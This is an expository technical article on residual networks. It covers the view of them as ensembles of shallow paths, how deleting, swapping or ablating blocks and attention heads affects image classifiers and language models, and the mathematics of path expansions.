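# Residual networks as ensembles of shallow paths, layer deletion and self-repair

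## Residual connections and how components are removed

A residual network is a neural network in which each block adds its output to its own input and passes on the sum. Image classifiers adopted the design in 2015, and the transformers behind today's language models use it throughout. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted single blocks from trained image networks and saw almost no loss of accuracy. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from language models and found that the rest of the network often partly compensated. A natural guess is that the second finding follows from the first, and that these networks repair themselves because they are built as running sums. Testing that guess requires specifying what the sum contains and what it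 means to remove a part of it.

### The residual block

Write yᵢ₋₁ for the input of block number i and yᵢ for its output. A residual block computes

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

where fᵢ is the part that training has to fit. In an image network fᵢ is typically two or three convolutions with normalisation and a simple nonlinearity between them. The bare term yᵢ₋₁ is the residual connection. A plain network lacks it: there yᵢ = fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁), three blocks compute f₃(f₂(f₁(y₀))), and data has only one way through.

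Applying the residual equation block after block gives

yₙ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₁) + … + fₙ(yₙ₋₁)

so the final state is the input plus every block's output. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, set this sum against the plain network, which (leaving out normalisation and nonlinearities) is a long product of matrices. The sum is easy to over-read, though. Its terms are not independent, since f₃ acts on y₂, and y₂ already contains what the first two blocks added. Taking out f₁ removes one term and also changes the input of every block after it. That dependence is why one can expand n blocks into 2ⁿ different routes from input to output, and also why a later block can react when an earlier one disappears.

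In the first residual networks the sum held only approximately, because each block applied a nonlinearity after the addition. The 2016 design moved normalisation and nonlinearity inside fᵢ, ahead of the convolutions, and left the running sum unchanged. Error on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, fell from 6.61% to 6.37% for a 110-layer network and from 5.93% to 5.46% for a 164-layer one. These counts refer to weight layers, and the 110-layer network has 54 residual blocks. Veit and colleagues used this later design for their CIFAR-10 deletions.

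### Why the connection was introduced

Residual connections were introduced to fix a training problem. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that plain networks, which lack these connections, got worse as they got deeper, even on the training images, which rules out overfitting. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a plain 18-layer network mislabelled 27.94% of the validation images and a 34-layer one mislabelled 28.54%. The deeper network could have done at least as well as the shallower one by copying its layers and having the extra layers pass their input through unchanged, but training did not find a solution that good, even with three times as many iterations.

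With a residual connection, passing the input through unchanged only requires fᵢ to be zero, which is far easier to learn than an exact copy built from convolutions and nonlinearities. The residual versions of the same two networks had error rates of 27.88% and 25.03%, with no extra parameters, so the deeper network now had the lower error. The 2015 paper also found that layer outputs were generally smaller in the residual networks than in those without residual connections, and smaller still in the deeper residual networks, so each layer changed the signal only a little. A small fᵢ is one reason why deleting a block might do little harm.

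Residual connections work, but it is less clear what problem they fix. In 2015, He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients (a training signal that shrinks as it travels back through many layers) were unlikely to be why deep plain networks were hard to train, since their plain networks used batch normalisation and the gradients they checked had healthy sizes. They conjectured that these networks converged very slowly instead, and left the question open. A year later, Veit and colleagues argued that residual connections succeed by avoiding vanishing gradients.

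Greater expressive power does not seem to explain why residual networks behave differently from plain ones. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) proves that every simplified residual block has a plain block that computes the same function, and vice versa, because the identity can be added to or subtracted from the convolution's weights. The simplified residual networks still performed better than plain ones after training. If this also holds for full-size networks, the difference comes from the solutions that training reaches rather than the functions the architecture can represent, and tolerance of damage may well have the same origin.

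### The transformer and its residual stream

The language models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Most later work on removing components uses the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). An embedding turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers follows, each with a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a value vector for each token, mixes those vectors according to an attention pattern, projects the result, and adds it to the vector at the current position. An MLP works on each position separately.

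Every head and every MLP adds its output to one running sum, the residual stream:

stream after layer ℓ = embedding + all head outputs up to ℓ + all MLP outputs up to ℓ

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the same formula for the standard modern design and concludes that components can affect one another only through the residual stream. The stream is a vector of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A single head often works in only 64 of those dimensions, so two heads can add to the stream without interfering with each other's output. Whatever a component adds stays there unless a later one cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this by adding the negative of something already present. If the component they cancel is removed, they have less to cancel, so the output may change less than the removed component's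 size would suggest.

GPT-2, Phi and Llama models run attention before the MLP in each layer, while Pythia models run both at once on the same input (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024, *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*). An MLP in a Pythia model therefore cannot respond to the removal of an attention head in its own layer.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the matrix acts on a sum, one can calculate a component's direct effect, which is how much its own output contributes to the logit of the correct token.

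Normalisation complicates this tidy picture. In current designs it acts on a copy of the stream before each attention or MLP step, and once more before the unembedding, so the stream itself stays a pure sum. Layer normalisation takes a vector x and computes

g · (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x) + b

with g and b learned in training. Many recent models use a variant without the subtraction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, follows the common practice of folding the learned parts into neighbouring weights, which leaves a single scaling factor that reweights the components' contributions.

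This is convenient for describing an intact model, but in removal experiments the scaling factor can change, because it depends on the whole stream. Suppose that removing a head shrinks the standard deviation of the final stream from 10 to 8. Each remaining contribution to the logits then grows by a quarter, although no other component has changed its output. Image networks with batch normalisation do not rescale in this way at test time, because they divide by constants stored during training. A language model can therefore compensate for a removal in at least one way that the image networks of 2016 could not.

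### Deleting, swapping and replacing

Deleting, or skipping, a block means running the trained network without it, with no retraining, so that only the residual connection remains and yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁. In a plain network, which has no residual connections, the block after the deleted one receives an input that has missed a processing step. Deleting a transformer layer removes all its attention heads and its MLP.

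A swap runs two blocks in each other's position. For neighbouring blocks the normal and the swapped computation are

normal: y + f₁(y) + f₂(y + f₁(y))

swapped: y + f₂(y) + f₁(y + f₂(y))

When two blocks are swapped, both still run and their outputs are still added to the sum, but each block receives an input it was not trained on. Lad and colleagues swapped only adjacent layers, while Veit and colleagues swapped randomly chosen pairs that could be far apart, which is a harsher test. Replacement overwrites one block's weights with another's, so one computation runs twice and the other is lost.

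### Three kinds of ablation

For single heads and MLPs the usual term is ablation, and the important choice is what to put in place of the missing output. Zero ablation puts in zero. Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over some reference text, and resample ablation its output on a different input. Take a head that adds 12 to the logit of some token on input A, 7 on input B and 11 on input C, an average of 10. Ablating it on input A gives:

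| Ablation | Value in place of 12 | Change in direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −12 |
| Mean | 10 | −2 |
| Resample from B | 7 | −5 |
| Resample from C | 11 | −1 |

The same head can seem crucial under zero ablation and almost unimportant under mean ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains this by writing a head's output as the sum of an average part and a part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the varying part. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) cites Neel Nanda's argument about an extreme case, a head that always adds 100. This head carries no information about the text, but zeroing it could break the model because all later components have adapted to that constant.

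Zero ablation is the oldest of the three methods for attention heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits it to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 zeroed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most of them mattered little. Its drawback is that it can give later components inputs unlike any in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found it too aggressive for reducing a model to the parts needed for one task, because more components had to be kept to maintain performance.

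Mean ablation is gentler, but the average may be a value that the component never produces, like the 10 in the table. Resample ablation always uses a real output, but the result depends on which one is drawn. In practice the two methods often agree. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) switched from one to the other and found little effect on their results. *Thinking Sparks!* kept to zero ablation because the mean variants it tried hardly distinguished one group of heads from another. It concludes from a large effect only that the model needs those heads under complete removal.

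The two findings at the start come from different kinds of experiment. Deleting a layer zero-ablates everything in it, whereas Rushing and Nanda resampled one head at a time. Applying a result from one kind to the other therefore requires an argument.

Experiments also differ in how much of the network is recomputed after a component is removed, and self-repair by later components can only show up if those components run again. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of ablation. In a full ablation, everything downstream runs again on the altered residual stream. In a pattern-preserving ablation, later heads keep their attention patterns from the intact run, so only the content they move can change. To isolate a head's direct effect, Gould and colleagues replaced its output with the ablated one at the very end of the model, where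 no later layer could respond.

### Measures of damage

The standard measure for image networks is the error rate, the share of test images that the network labels wrongly. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, random guessing gives an error rate of 90%.

Measuring damage to a language model requires more than one metric. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, where the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the damaged model's predictions with the intact model's, regardless of which token actually came next. It is the sum over all tokens t of P(t) · log(P(t)/Q(t)), where P(t) is the intact model's probability for token t and Q(t) is the damaged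 model's. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Agreement on the top token, which Lad and colleagues call "relative accuracy", is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. It measures faithfulness to the original model, including its mistakes, rather than whether the predictions are correct.

These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose the intact model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the damaged model gives them 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. The top token is the same, so top-token agreement shows no damage, but the KL divergence is about 0.046, using natural logarithms. If the second token is the actual next token, perplexity at that position improves from 3.3 to 2.5. When two tokens are nearly tied, a shift from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51 counts as a full disagreement on the top token, even though the KL divergence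 is below 0.001.

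## Expanding a residual network into paths

The claim that a residual network behaves like an ensemble begins with a piece of algebra. Veit and colleagues took the residual equation for the last of three blocks,

y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂)

and replaced y₂ with its own definition, y₁ + f₂(y₁):

y₃ = y₁ + f₂(y₁) + f₃(y₁ + f₂(y₁))

Replacing y₁ with y₀ + f₁(y₀) in the same way gives

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

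The last line has four terms, but y₀ appears in it eight times. Each appearance corresponds to one route from input to output, through the blocks whose functions enclose it. The last y₀, for instance, goes through f₁, then f₂, then f₃. Veit and colleagues call each route a path and this expansion the unraveled view of the network.

Each path can be identified by a binary code with one digit per block, which is 1 if the path enters the block and 0 if it skips it. In a three-block network, 101 is the path that enters the first and third blocks. A network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, so each added block doubles the number. The input to block i combines 2ⁱ⁻¹ paths through the earlier blocks.

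Deleting the second block removes every path whose second digit is 1 (010, 110, 011 and 111) and leaves 000, 100, 001 and 101. Deleting any one block from a network of any depth likewise removes exactly half of the paths. Ten deletions from a network of 54 blocks therefore leave 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths, about one in a thousand. The 2016 paper gives this fraction as roughly 10⁻⁶, which looks like a mistake.

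Veit and colleagues used this count to explain why their residual networks tolerated deletions and a plain network, with its single path, did not. They also pointed out that a plain network has many paths if one traces them neuron by neuron. Three layers of 100 neurons each contain a million such paths, but all of them run through every layer, so deleting a layer breaks them all. A residual network tolerates a deletion because some of its paths bypass the missing block, not simply because it has many paths.

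### How much each path contributes

Counting paths does not show how much each one contributes. Take three blocks that add 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 of their input, and start from y₀ = 1. The output is 1.1 × 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.716, and multiplying out (1 + 0.1)(1 + 0.2)(1 + 0.3) gives one term per path:

| Code | Blocks entered | Contribution | After deleting block 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | none | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
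| 010 | 2 | 0.2 | removed |
| 001 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 110 | 1, 2 | 0.02 | removed |
| 101 | 1, 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 011 | 2, 3 | 0.06 | removed |
| 111 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.006 | removed |
| Total | | 1.716 | 1.43 |

Deleting any one of the three blocks removes four of the eight paths. Deleting the first block reduces the output by 9.1%, deleting the second reduces it by 0.286, or 16.7%, and deleting the third reduces it by 23.1%. In this network, deleting a block that adds a fraction a of its input removes a/(1 + a) of the output, regardless of how many other blocks there are. If each of 54 blocks added 1% of its input, deleting one would remove about nine quadrillion paths but only about 1% of the output.

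The halved path count therefore cannot explain on its own why deleting a block does little harm. If every block doubled its input, a deletion would still leave half the paths, but it would also halve the output. The small effect of a deletion depends heavily on each block adding little to its input.

The example also shows one way the network differs from an ordinary ensemble. An ensemble usually averages its members' predictions, so dropping a few members leaves the output on the same scale. A residual network adds the outputs of its paths, so removing some of them changes the size of the sum. Veit and colleagues accept that residual networks are not strict ensembles and claim only that they behave similarly.

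The split into eight terms is exact because the blocks are linear. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, give the general form for n blocks that each multiply their input by a matrix. The output is a sum over all 2ⁿ subsets of blocks, and each term applies the matrices of one subset in order. They suggest measuring each path's importance by the size of its matrix product.

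### Why nonlinear blocks break the sum

Blocks in real networks are nonlinear, so applying a block to a sum generally gives a different result from applying it to each part and adding the results. Let y₀ = 0.6, f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = max(x − 1, 0). The first block turns 0.6 into 1.2. The second adds f₂(1.2) = 0.2, so the output is 1.4.

If we treat each path as a separate small network, the path that skips both blocks gives 0.6, and so does the path through f₁ alone. The path through f₂ alone gives f₂(0.6) = 0, and the path through both gives f₂(f₁(0.6)) = f₂(0.6) = 0. These add up to 1.2, which is 0.2 less than the full network's output. No single path produces the missing 0.2, because f₂ outputs it only when its input is the sum of the two 0.6 contributions.

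This dependence also affects deletion. Deleting f₁, which had added 0.6, lowers the output by 0.8, from 1.4 to 0.6, because the input to f₂ is now too small for it to respond. If f₂ had the opposite sign and subtracted 0.2 in the intact network, deleting f₁ would lower the output by only 0.4, from 1.0 to 0.6. Both networks have the same four paths, so whether a later block makes a deletion worse or partly compensates for it depends on the functions that training has produced.

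Chen and colleagues accordingly distinguish between the forward computation and the gradient. The forward computation of a nonlinear network separates only into the running sum, whose number of terms grows linearly with depth. The gradient does separate into exponentially many. For three blocks that act on single numbers, the chain rule gives

dy₃/dy₀ = (1 + f₃′)(1 + f₂′)(1 + f₁′)

where each derivative uses the input that its block actually received. This product multiplies out into exactly eight terms, one per path. Measuring how much gradient flows along paths of a given length is therefore well defined, even though the output has no such split.

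### A dispute over the path sum

It is easy to overlook this distinction. *The residual expansion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed a general way of analysing transformers that wrote the output as

T(x) = x + Σ Cᵢ(x) + Σ Cᵢ(Cⱼ(x)) + …

where each C is an attention head or an MLP, and the later sums run over pairs, triples and longer chains of components. Joseph Miller first commented that this matched a decomposition already in use. On rereading the post he objected that it was wrong, because in a single layer MLP(Att(x) + x) does not equal MLP(Att(x)) + MLP(x). The post now carries a note conceding that its mathematics was wrong.

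Miller set out two related statements that do hold. The first is that the residual stream is a running sum. The second is that the network can be unraveled into separate paths, which does not imply that its output is the sum of what those paths would compute separately. In the three-block formula above, y₀ does appear eight times, but several of those appearances are inside the same f₂ or f₃.

In the comments on *The residual expansion*, Miller argued that paths are useful even if they do not add up, because researchers can still intervene on them. Veit and colleagues had found that the network mostly did not need its long paths, and researchers can use causal scrubbing to intervene on individual paths and find out which of them matter for a given behaviour. The reply was that an ensemble should have independent members, whereas overlapping paths interact, so ablating one path can change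 what another computes. According to the same reply, this interaction seemed to be the mechanism behind redundancy. That does not work as a general explanation, because in the first version of the example above, the interaction between f₁ and f₂ made the deletion more damaging.

Another commenter suggested that the departures from linearity might be small in practice, since people can often merge two models by combining their weights, but conceded that people often prefer subtler methods than linear interpolation. This evidence is indirect, because merging depends on how a network responds to changes in its weights, while the path sum requires each block to be linear in its input.

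### The Residual Expansion Theorem

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, set out to put the ensemble view on a firm mathematical footing. They give each block a scale λ, so that block i turns z into z + λFᵢ(z), and expand the output of all n blocks in powers of λ:

R(z) = z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ Fⱼ′(z)Fᵢ(z) + O(λ³)

The second sum runs over all pairs in which block i comes before block j. Fⱼ′(z) is the Jacobian of block j at z, the matrix of partial derivatives that describes how the block's output responds to a small change in its input. O(λ³) covers the terms that shrink at least as fast as λ³ as λ goes to zero.

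The proof adds one block at a time. The last block receives z plus λ times the sum of the earlier outputs, plus smaller terms. A Taylor expansion around z splits its output into Fₙ(z), its output on z alone, and λFₙ′(z)ΣFᵢ(z), its response to the earlier blocks' contributions. Multiplying by λ gives one term for the last block alone and one for its pairing with each earlier block. An affine decoding step, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant, then maps the sum to the output term by term. Dherin and Munn interpret the result as a hierarchy that starts with a base model with no blocks, then adds an ensemble of n one-block models, then an ensemble of two-block models, one for each pair of blocks.

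They describe the expansion as exact, but they prove a narrower result. The Taylor step requires the blocks to be differentiable around z. Assuming an affine decoder excludes the normalisation at the end of a transformer, unless its scaling factor is held fixed. The proof controls the remainder only for small λ, but λ is 1 in an ordinary residual network.

The theorem avoids Miller's objection because it does not treat a path through two blocks as one block applied to the other's output. A small example shows the difference. Take z = 1, F₁(x) = 0.5x and F₂(x) = x². The two scaled blocks give

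1 + 0.5λ + λ(1 + 0.5λ)² = 1 + 1.5λ + λ² + 0.25λ³

The coefficient of λ² is F₂′(1)F₁(1) = 2 × 0.5 = 1, as the theorem predicts. Applying F₂ to the output of F₁ alone gives 0.5² = 0.25, which appears only in the λ³ term. With λ = 1, the network's output is 3.75, and the theorem's terms up to λ² add up to 3.5. The forum post's formula leaves out the interaction that the expansion includes, and gives 1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.75.

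The drawback is that its two-block "models" cannot be run separately as shallow networks, because the Jacobian Fⱼ′(z) depends on the full state z, including the part that arrived through the residual connection. Dherin and Munn acknowledge this and add that terms beyond λ² involve higher derivatives and are much harder to interpret. With three blocks, one of the λ³ terms applies the second derivative of F₃ to the outputs of F₁ and F₂ jointly. That term combines two paths, so no single binary code describes it.

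The theorem also does not settle what happens at λ = 1. In the earlier example with y₀ = 0.6, the function max(x − 1, 0) and all its derivatives are zero at 0.6, so the series gives an output of 1.2 at λ = 1 however many terms one includes. The actual output is 1.4. The series is correct only while λ is at most 2/3, because above that the input of the second block exceeds 1. A smooth function that bends quickly near 1 can cause the same failure, since its Taylor series around 0.6 may not converge as far out as 1.2.

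Many image networks are built from functions of this kind, which consist of straight pieces joined at corners. If each block's actual input lies on the same straight piece as z, the expansion stops after 2ⁿ terms and is exact even at λ = 1. This condition has to be checked empirically for a given network.

Chen and colleagues deal with the problem by keeping the error explicit. They replace a function of a sum with a weighted average of Taylor polynomials, each centred on one part of the sum, plus a remainder. They present the method as a way of rewriting the computation rather than approximating it, and they do not expect the remainder to vanish as the polynomials' degree rises. In their experiments the remainder could still be small, with a cosine similarity close to 1 between the expansion's logits and the model's. In the example with y₀ = 0.6, every polynomial is zero and the remainder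 is the entire 0.2.

Dherin and Munn's experiments concern training stability. They argue that the number of terms of order k grows roughly as nᵏ/k!, so the output of a deep network should explode without scaling or normalisation. On CIFAR-10, an unscaled network without batch normalisation reached 85.2% accuracy at depth 10 but could not be trained at depth 100. Accuracy at depth 100 was 87.5% with λ = 1/n and 89.0% with λ = 1/√n. An unscaled network with batch normalisation also reached 89.0%.

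These results support scaling, but they are weak evidence for the ensemble interpretation, because any account in which signals grow from block to block predicts the same instability. If each of a hundred blocks adds 10% of its input, for example, the signal grows by a factor of almost 14,000. The results also do not show that the low-order terms dominate. By Dherin and Munn's count, the terms of order k can grow as nᵏᐟ²/k! when λ = 1/√n, so the higher-order terms need not be small at the scale that performed better.

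### Attention-only transformers

A restricted kind of transformer does have an exact path expansion of its forward computation. Elhage and colleagues studied models with attention heads but no MLPs, biases or layer normalisation. The only remaining nonlinearity is the softmax that computes the attention patterns. If those patterns are frozen at their values for a given input, each head becomes a fixed linear map, and the whole model can be multiplied out like the numbers in the table above.

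For two layers, the expansion gives a direct path from embedding to unembedding, one term for each head, and one term for each pair of heads from different layers. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it has its own attention pattern, the product of the two heads' patterns, and its own matrix, the product of their matrices. The number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of layers.

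They also found a way to measure how much the longer paths matter without computing each term. They first ran the model and recorded its attention patterns, which they held fixed in all later runs. In the second run, they saved each head's output but added zeros to the residual stream in its place, so only the direct path contributed to the prediction. In the third run, they added the saved outputs, which brought in paths through one head, and saved the heads' new outputs for the next run. Each further run allowed paths through one more head. The change in loss from one run to the next is the marginal effect of the paths added in that run.

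In their two-layer model, paths through two heads had only a small effect. The heads could still depend on one another, because an early head can influence where a later head attends, and freezing the attention patterns hides that influence. The same model contained induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. These heads relied completely on a head in the previous layer to determine where they attended. Elhage and colleagues therefore limited their conclusion to the content that heads pass to one another.

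The same limitation applies to ablation. If the attention patterns are frozen and there is no normalisation, zero-ablating a head subtracts exactly the paths that run through it. If the patterns are recomputed after the ablation, the remaining paths can change too. The exact expansion also doesn't cover MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

### The cost of deleting and of swapping

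The expansion is still useful for estimating what different interventions cost when blocks make small changes. Consider two neighbouring blocks with input x. Let g₁ and g₂ be the outputs that each would produce on x, and J₁ and J₂ their Jacobians at x. In the normal order the second block receives x + g₁, so its output is approximately g₂ + J₂g₁. To the same accuracy, the results are:

- normal order: x + g₁ + g₂ + J₂g₁
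- block 1 deleted: x + g₂
- blocks swapped: x + g₁ + g₂ + J₁g₂

Deleting block 1 therefore removes g₁ + J₂g₁ from the output. If J₂ is small, the amount removed is about the size of g₁. If J₂g₁ points in the opposite direction to g₁, the second block was partly cancelling the first, and the deletion removes less than g₁.

Swapping the blocks changes the result by J₁g₂ − J₂g₁, a difference between two products of a Jacobian and an output. The standalone g₁ and g₂ terms cancel because both blocks still run. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) uses this expression to compare swapping with replacement, which for neighbouring blocks changes the result by about the difference between g₁ and g₂.

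For example, let x have two coordinates, both equal to 1. Block 1 adds a tenth of the first coordinate to the second, and block 2 adds a tenth of the second coordinate to the first. Swapping the blocks changes the output from (1.11, 1.10) to (1.10, 1.11), a difference of 0.01 in each coordinate. Deleting block 1 instead gives (1.10, 1.00), which changes the second coordinate by 0.10. The swap changes each coordinate by about a tenth of that amount because the Jacobians have size 0.1.

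Path counting does not predict this ratio. Swapping two adjacent blocks changes only the paths that pass through both, which are a quarter of the total, while deleting one block removes half. If damage depended only on the number of paths affected, a swap would do half as much damage as a deletion, whatever the blocks compute.

The estimate depends on the size of the Jacobians, which are often not small in language models. On ten prompts, Garcia measured the norm of each layer's Jacobian, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a small change. In GPT-2 Medium, the average norm fell from 1.82 in layer 1 to 0.75 in layer 20 (counting from layer 0), and only layer 20 had a norm below 1 on every prompt. In Pythia-410M, no layer averaged below 1.05, and the last reached 12.3. Jacobians of this size also make the first-order terms a less reliable approximation.

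A swap can still have little effect under these conditions. The norm measures how much a layer stretches its input in the direction it stretches most, and the neighbour's output may point elsewhere. The products J₁g₂ and J₂g₁ can also cancel, because they are nearly equal when neighbouring layers compute nearly the same function. Garcia suggests that they may also come close to cancelling for some layers with quite different functions. We cannot tell from the norms alone how often this happens.

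Swapping blocks that are farther apart should change the network's output more. Exchanging two blocks k positions apart reverses the order of 2k − 1 pairs of blocks, since each of the two also switches order with every block between them, and each reversed pair adds a difference of the same kind. Garcia's measurements on two models with 152 million parameters, trained from scratch, fit this pattern. In one model, the KL divergence after a swap was typically 0.35 times that after a replacement for neighbouring layers, 0.80 times for layers two apart and 1.16 times for layers three apart. In the other, the ratio rose from 0.56 for neighbouring layers to 1.24 for layers three apart.

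## Deleting and reordering blocks in image networks

Veit and colleagues proposed the path picture to explain how trained networks respond to damage. Their main test network had 110 layers in 54 residual blocks and classified CIFAR-10 images. They repeated the block deletions on a 200-layer ImageNet network with 66 blocks. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG, a plain convolutional network without residual connections, and gave every layer 128 channels so they could remove any one without a size mismatch. All three networks had standard training, which did not prepare them for deletions.

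### Deleting one block

Deleting any single layer of the VGG network raised its error on CIFAR-10 to about 90%, which is chance level, while deleting most single residual blocks made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the downsampling blocks, which shrink the feature maps and increase the number of channels. Deleting one of these raised error modestly on CIFAR-10 and somewhat more on ImageNet. A 110-layer CIFAR-10 network has three groups of 18 blocks, and the second and third groups each begin with a downsampling block. Without that block, only a simple conversion brings the features to the new size, and every later block depends on the result.

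Veit and colleagues attributed the contrast with VGG to the residual network's many paths, but the two networks also differ in other ways. A VGG layer is one of 15, while a residual block is one of 54. A VGG layer also replaces its input, whereas a residual block may change it only a little. A fairer control would be a residual network with about 15 blocks that each change the signal a lot. With 15 blocks it would have 32,768 paths, so if the path explanation is right, it should tolerate a deletion well.

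### Deleting many blocks

Veit and colleagues then deleted up to 20 randomly chosen blocks at once. Error rose smoothly with the number of deletions. With ten blocks deleted, it was near 0.2, compared with about 0.06 for the full network, and with 20 deleted, performance dropped severely.

Accuracy falls gradually, from 94% to about 80% after ten deletions. They describe this loss as slight, and it may look that way in terms of accuracy, but the network makes more than three times as many mistakes as before.

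### Shuffling blocks

Veit and colleagues also swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks and measured the disorder with Kendall's tau, which is the share of all block pairs still in their original order minus the share now reversed. Tau is 1 for an unchanged network and −1 for a complete reversal. Error rose smoothly as tau fell from 1 to 0.84.

A tau of 0.84 reflects fairly mild shuffling. The 54 blocks form 1,431 pairs, and if tau covers all of them, about 114 have changed order. Veit and colleagues swapped only blocks of compatible dimensions and left the downsampling blocks in place, so each swap stayed within one of the three groups. A random swap within a group reverses about 11 pairs on average, so roughly ten swaps would bring tau down to 0.84. They say that the shuffling moves high-level transformations ahead of low-level ones, but this holds only within a group, and no block from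 the last group ever ran before one from the first.

Even partial tolerance of reordering suggests that not every block needs the exact output of the one before it, because otherwise the first swap should have broken the network.

### From smooth decline to an ensemble

The performance of these residual networks changes smoothly with the number of valid paths, just as an ensemble's performance changes smoothly with the number of its members. Veit and colleagues conclude from this that residual networks behave like ensembles.

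A smooth decline doesn't show that a network is an ensemble, because other systems decline smoothly too. Suppose the right answer is 54 and each of 54 blocks adds 1 to a running total. Deleting ten blocks gives 44, and deleting 20 gives 34. The total declines smoothly, although no block estimates the answer and the network doesn't average anything. It is always too low because each deletion removes part of the answer. Now suppose that 54 independent members each make a noisy estimate of the answer and the system averages them. Deleting ten members leaves the average centred on 54 and increases its typical error by only 11%.

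The size of the damage is also hard to explain if the paths form an ensemble of independent members. After ten deletions, 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths remain, and averaging over 2⁴⁴ independent members would be practically as good as averaging over 2⁵⁴, yet the error more than tripled. Veit and colleagues claim only that the paths do not strongly depend on each other, and all the paths draw on the same 54 blocks. The number of paths is therefore a poor guide to the number of ensemble members.

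If "behave like ensembles" means only that performance declines smoothly, the conclusion just repeats the second premise. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) cites the same deletion results as strong support for a different conclusion, that adjacent layers encode similar representations.

### Training with missing blocks

A residual network can also learn to work with blocks missing. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, switched off a random set of blocks for each small batch of training images. Block ℓ of L stays active with probability

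p(ℓ) = 1 − (ℓ/L)(1 − p(L))

and they set p(L), the value for the last block, to 0.5. In a network of 54 blocks, the first block is active 99% of the time, the 27th 75% and the last 50%, which makes about 40 active blocks on average. At test time all blocks run, and the method multiplies each block's output by its probability of having been active.

On CIFAR-10, stochastic depth lowered the error of a 110-layer network from 6.41% to 5.25%. On ImageNet it did not lower the error, which was 21.98% with stochastic depth and 21.78% without it. Huang and colleagues offered two explanations for the improvements. Shorter networks receive stronger gradients during training, and the procedure implicitly trains an ensemble of 2ᴸ networks that share their weights. We cannot determine which explanation is right from lower test error alone.

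Veit and colleagues repeated their single-block deletions on a network trained with stochastic depth. It was only slightly more resilient than an ordinary residual network, and the improvement seemed to be confined to the downsampling blocks. They took this as evidence that ordinary residual networks already depend little on individual blocks. They may be right, but single deletions could hardly have revealed a larger benefit, because the ordinary network already lost almost no accuracy when one block was deleted.

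Training with stochastic depth helps much more when many blocks are missing. Korol, Beck and Castrillon (2025), in *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference*, skipped varying numbers of blocks in 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and found that networks trained this way were far more resilient. With 20 blocks skipped, one lost only 0.23 percentage points of accuracy. Veit and colleagues saw a severe drop at 20 deletions, but the two results aren't directly comparable because they chose blocks at random, while Korol and colleagues skipped the blocks whose individual removal did the least damage. Korol and colleagues also used the test images to identify those blocks, which may make the loss look too small. Their comparison of the two training methods avoids this problem because it covers 500 skipping configurations. It suggests that ordinary residual networks are less like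 ensembles than single deletions imply.

Accuracy also depends heavily on which blocks are skipped. When Korol and colleagues skipped 37 of the 54 blocks, the best and worst choices differed by 49.61 percentage points in accuracy, even though every choice leaves exactly 2¹⁷ paths.

*Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) reports a similar result in ResNets, the standard residual image networks. Resetting several trained layers to their initial values at once did much more harm than resetting them one at a time. The network performed far better when those layers were instead frozen at their initial values throughout training. The remaining layers could therefore compensate for much of the loss, but only if they were trained with the other layers frozen.

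### Vision transformers

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens, with attention and an MLP in every block. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), including Veit, found in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* that they could remove any single block except the first without a substantial loss of accuracy. When they removed several random blocks but kept the first, accuracy fell gradually, and it fell faster in smaller models.

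Models pre-trained on more images were less robust to block removal. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggested that these models may make fuller use of their blocks. More pre-training data does not change the number of paths, so path counting cannot explain this result.

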